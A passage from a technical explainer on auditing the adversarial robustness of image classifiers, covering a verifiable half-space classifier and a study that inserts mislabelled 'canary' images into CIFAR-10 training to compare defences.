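If the verifier accepts, no point within $r$ of $x$ has a different label, even if a malicious supplier chose all the numbers. If the supplier ran the algorithm honestly and it succeeded, the verifier accepts all but a fraction of order $r+\epsilon$ of inputs. This second guarantee assumes a roughly bell-shaped input distribution (subgaussian, isotropic and log-concave).

Corollary 1.5, which states these guarantees, assumes that P = BPP, meaning that any yes-or-no problem an efficient randomized algorithm can solve also has an efficient deterministic algorithm. Many complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The second step normally relies on random samples, and the assumption is needed to replace it with a deterministic version, which makes the verifier's acceptance completely reliable. Without the assumption, the user can take the numbers from the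 supplier and build the classifier with the user's own random samples. The check is then correct with probability $1-\delta$ over those samples.

This doesn't contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the format is too restricted for the supplier to hide adversarial points near the inputs that pass. The user still has to trust the supplier that the classifier is nearly as accurate as the best half-space, but can easily measure its actual error rate on labelled inputs. The fraction of those inputs that the classifier mislabels or the verifier rejects gives an upper limit on the robust loss.

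This is only a proof of principle, because training and verification both take time of order $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 784 dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{289}$ steps.

### Adding mislabelled examples to the training data

An auditor with access to the training process can run experiments that are impossible on a finished classifier. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) borrow an idea from data privacy audits. They insert specially chosen examples, called canaries, into the training data and see how the trained network treats them.

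Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They first train a reference network and use its scores and gradients to find 500 images that probably lie close to a decision boundary. They give each image the wrong label that the reference network scores highest, without changing the image itself, and train a new network with a standard defence against attacks. Then they select the canaries for which the new network has learned the wrong label, and search for a small perturbation that restores the original label. Each pixel value may change by up to 8 levels out of 255.

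| Defence | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks on ordinary images | Canaries with the wrong label learned | Of these, restored by a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three defences look similar by the usual measures but differ considerably on the canaries. With Madry adversarial training, changes of up to 4 levels restore 61% of the learned canaries. Other random seeds give similar results.

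Jung and Szyller's control experiment suggests a more modest reading of the high rates than their own, which is that the rates reveal failures standard evaluation misses. They matched each canary with an untouched training image of the same class and about the same estimated distance from a boundary. The network gave 23.8% of these images the wrong label that the reference network ranked highest. A perturbation restored the correct label for 99.2% of those mislabeled images, and the changes needed were smaller on average than for the canaries. The high restoration rate therefore doesn't depend on inserting wrong labels. Much of it comes from choosing images near a boundary and looking only at those the network gets wrong, and inserting wrong labels mainly makes such cases more common.

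The two attack rates also measure different things, because attacks on ordinary images turn a correct label into a wrong one and the canary test does the reverse. An image that the network mislabels already counts towards the robust loss, so restoring its label shows that it lies in the margin area but doesn't raise the robust loss. Learning a label more firmly can also make the test harder to pass. When Jung and Szyller included each canary ten times in a related experiment, the share of wrong labels that the network learned rose from 25% to 60%, but the share that perturbations restored fell from 66% to 36%.

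They also tested networks with certified defences. For randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, as should be the case when certificates are valid. The small radius on canaries shows that some images can have almost no protection even when the average radius is much larger.

The audit takes less than a minute once the networks are trained, but the full procedure also needs a reference network, and training each network takes about an hour and a half with Madry adversarial training. The audit is most useful to a developer who wants to find the weak points of a training method. A dishonest supplier could cooperate with the audit and then deliver a different network. Even if the supplier delivers the audited network, the audit relies on attacks that an outsider can run, so it would miss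 adversarial points that only the holder of a secret key can find.
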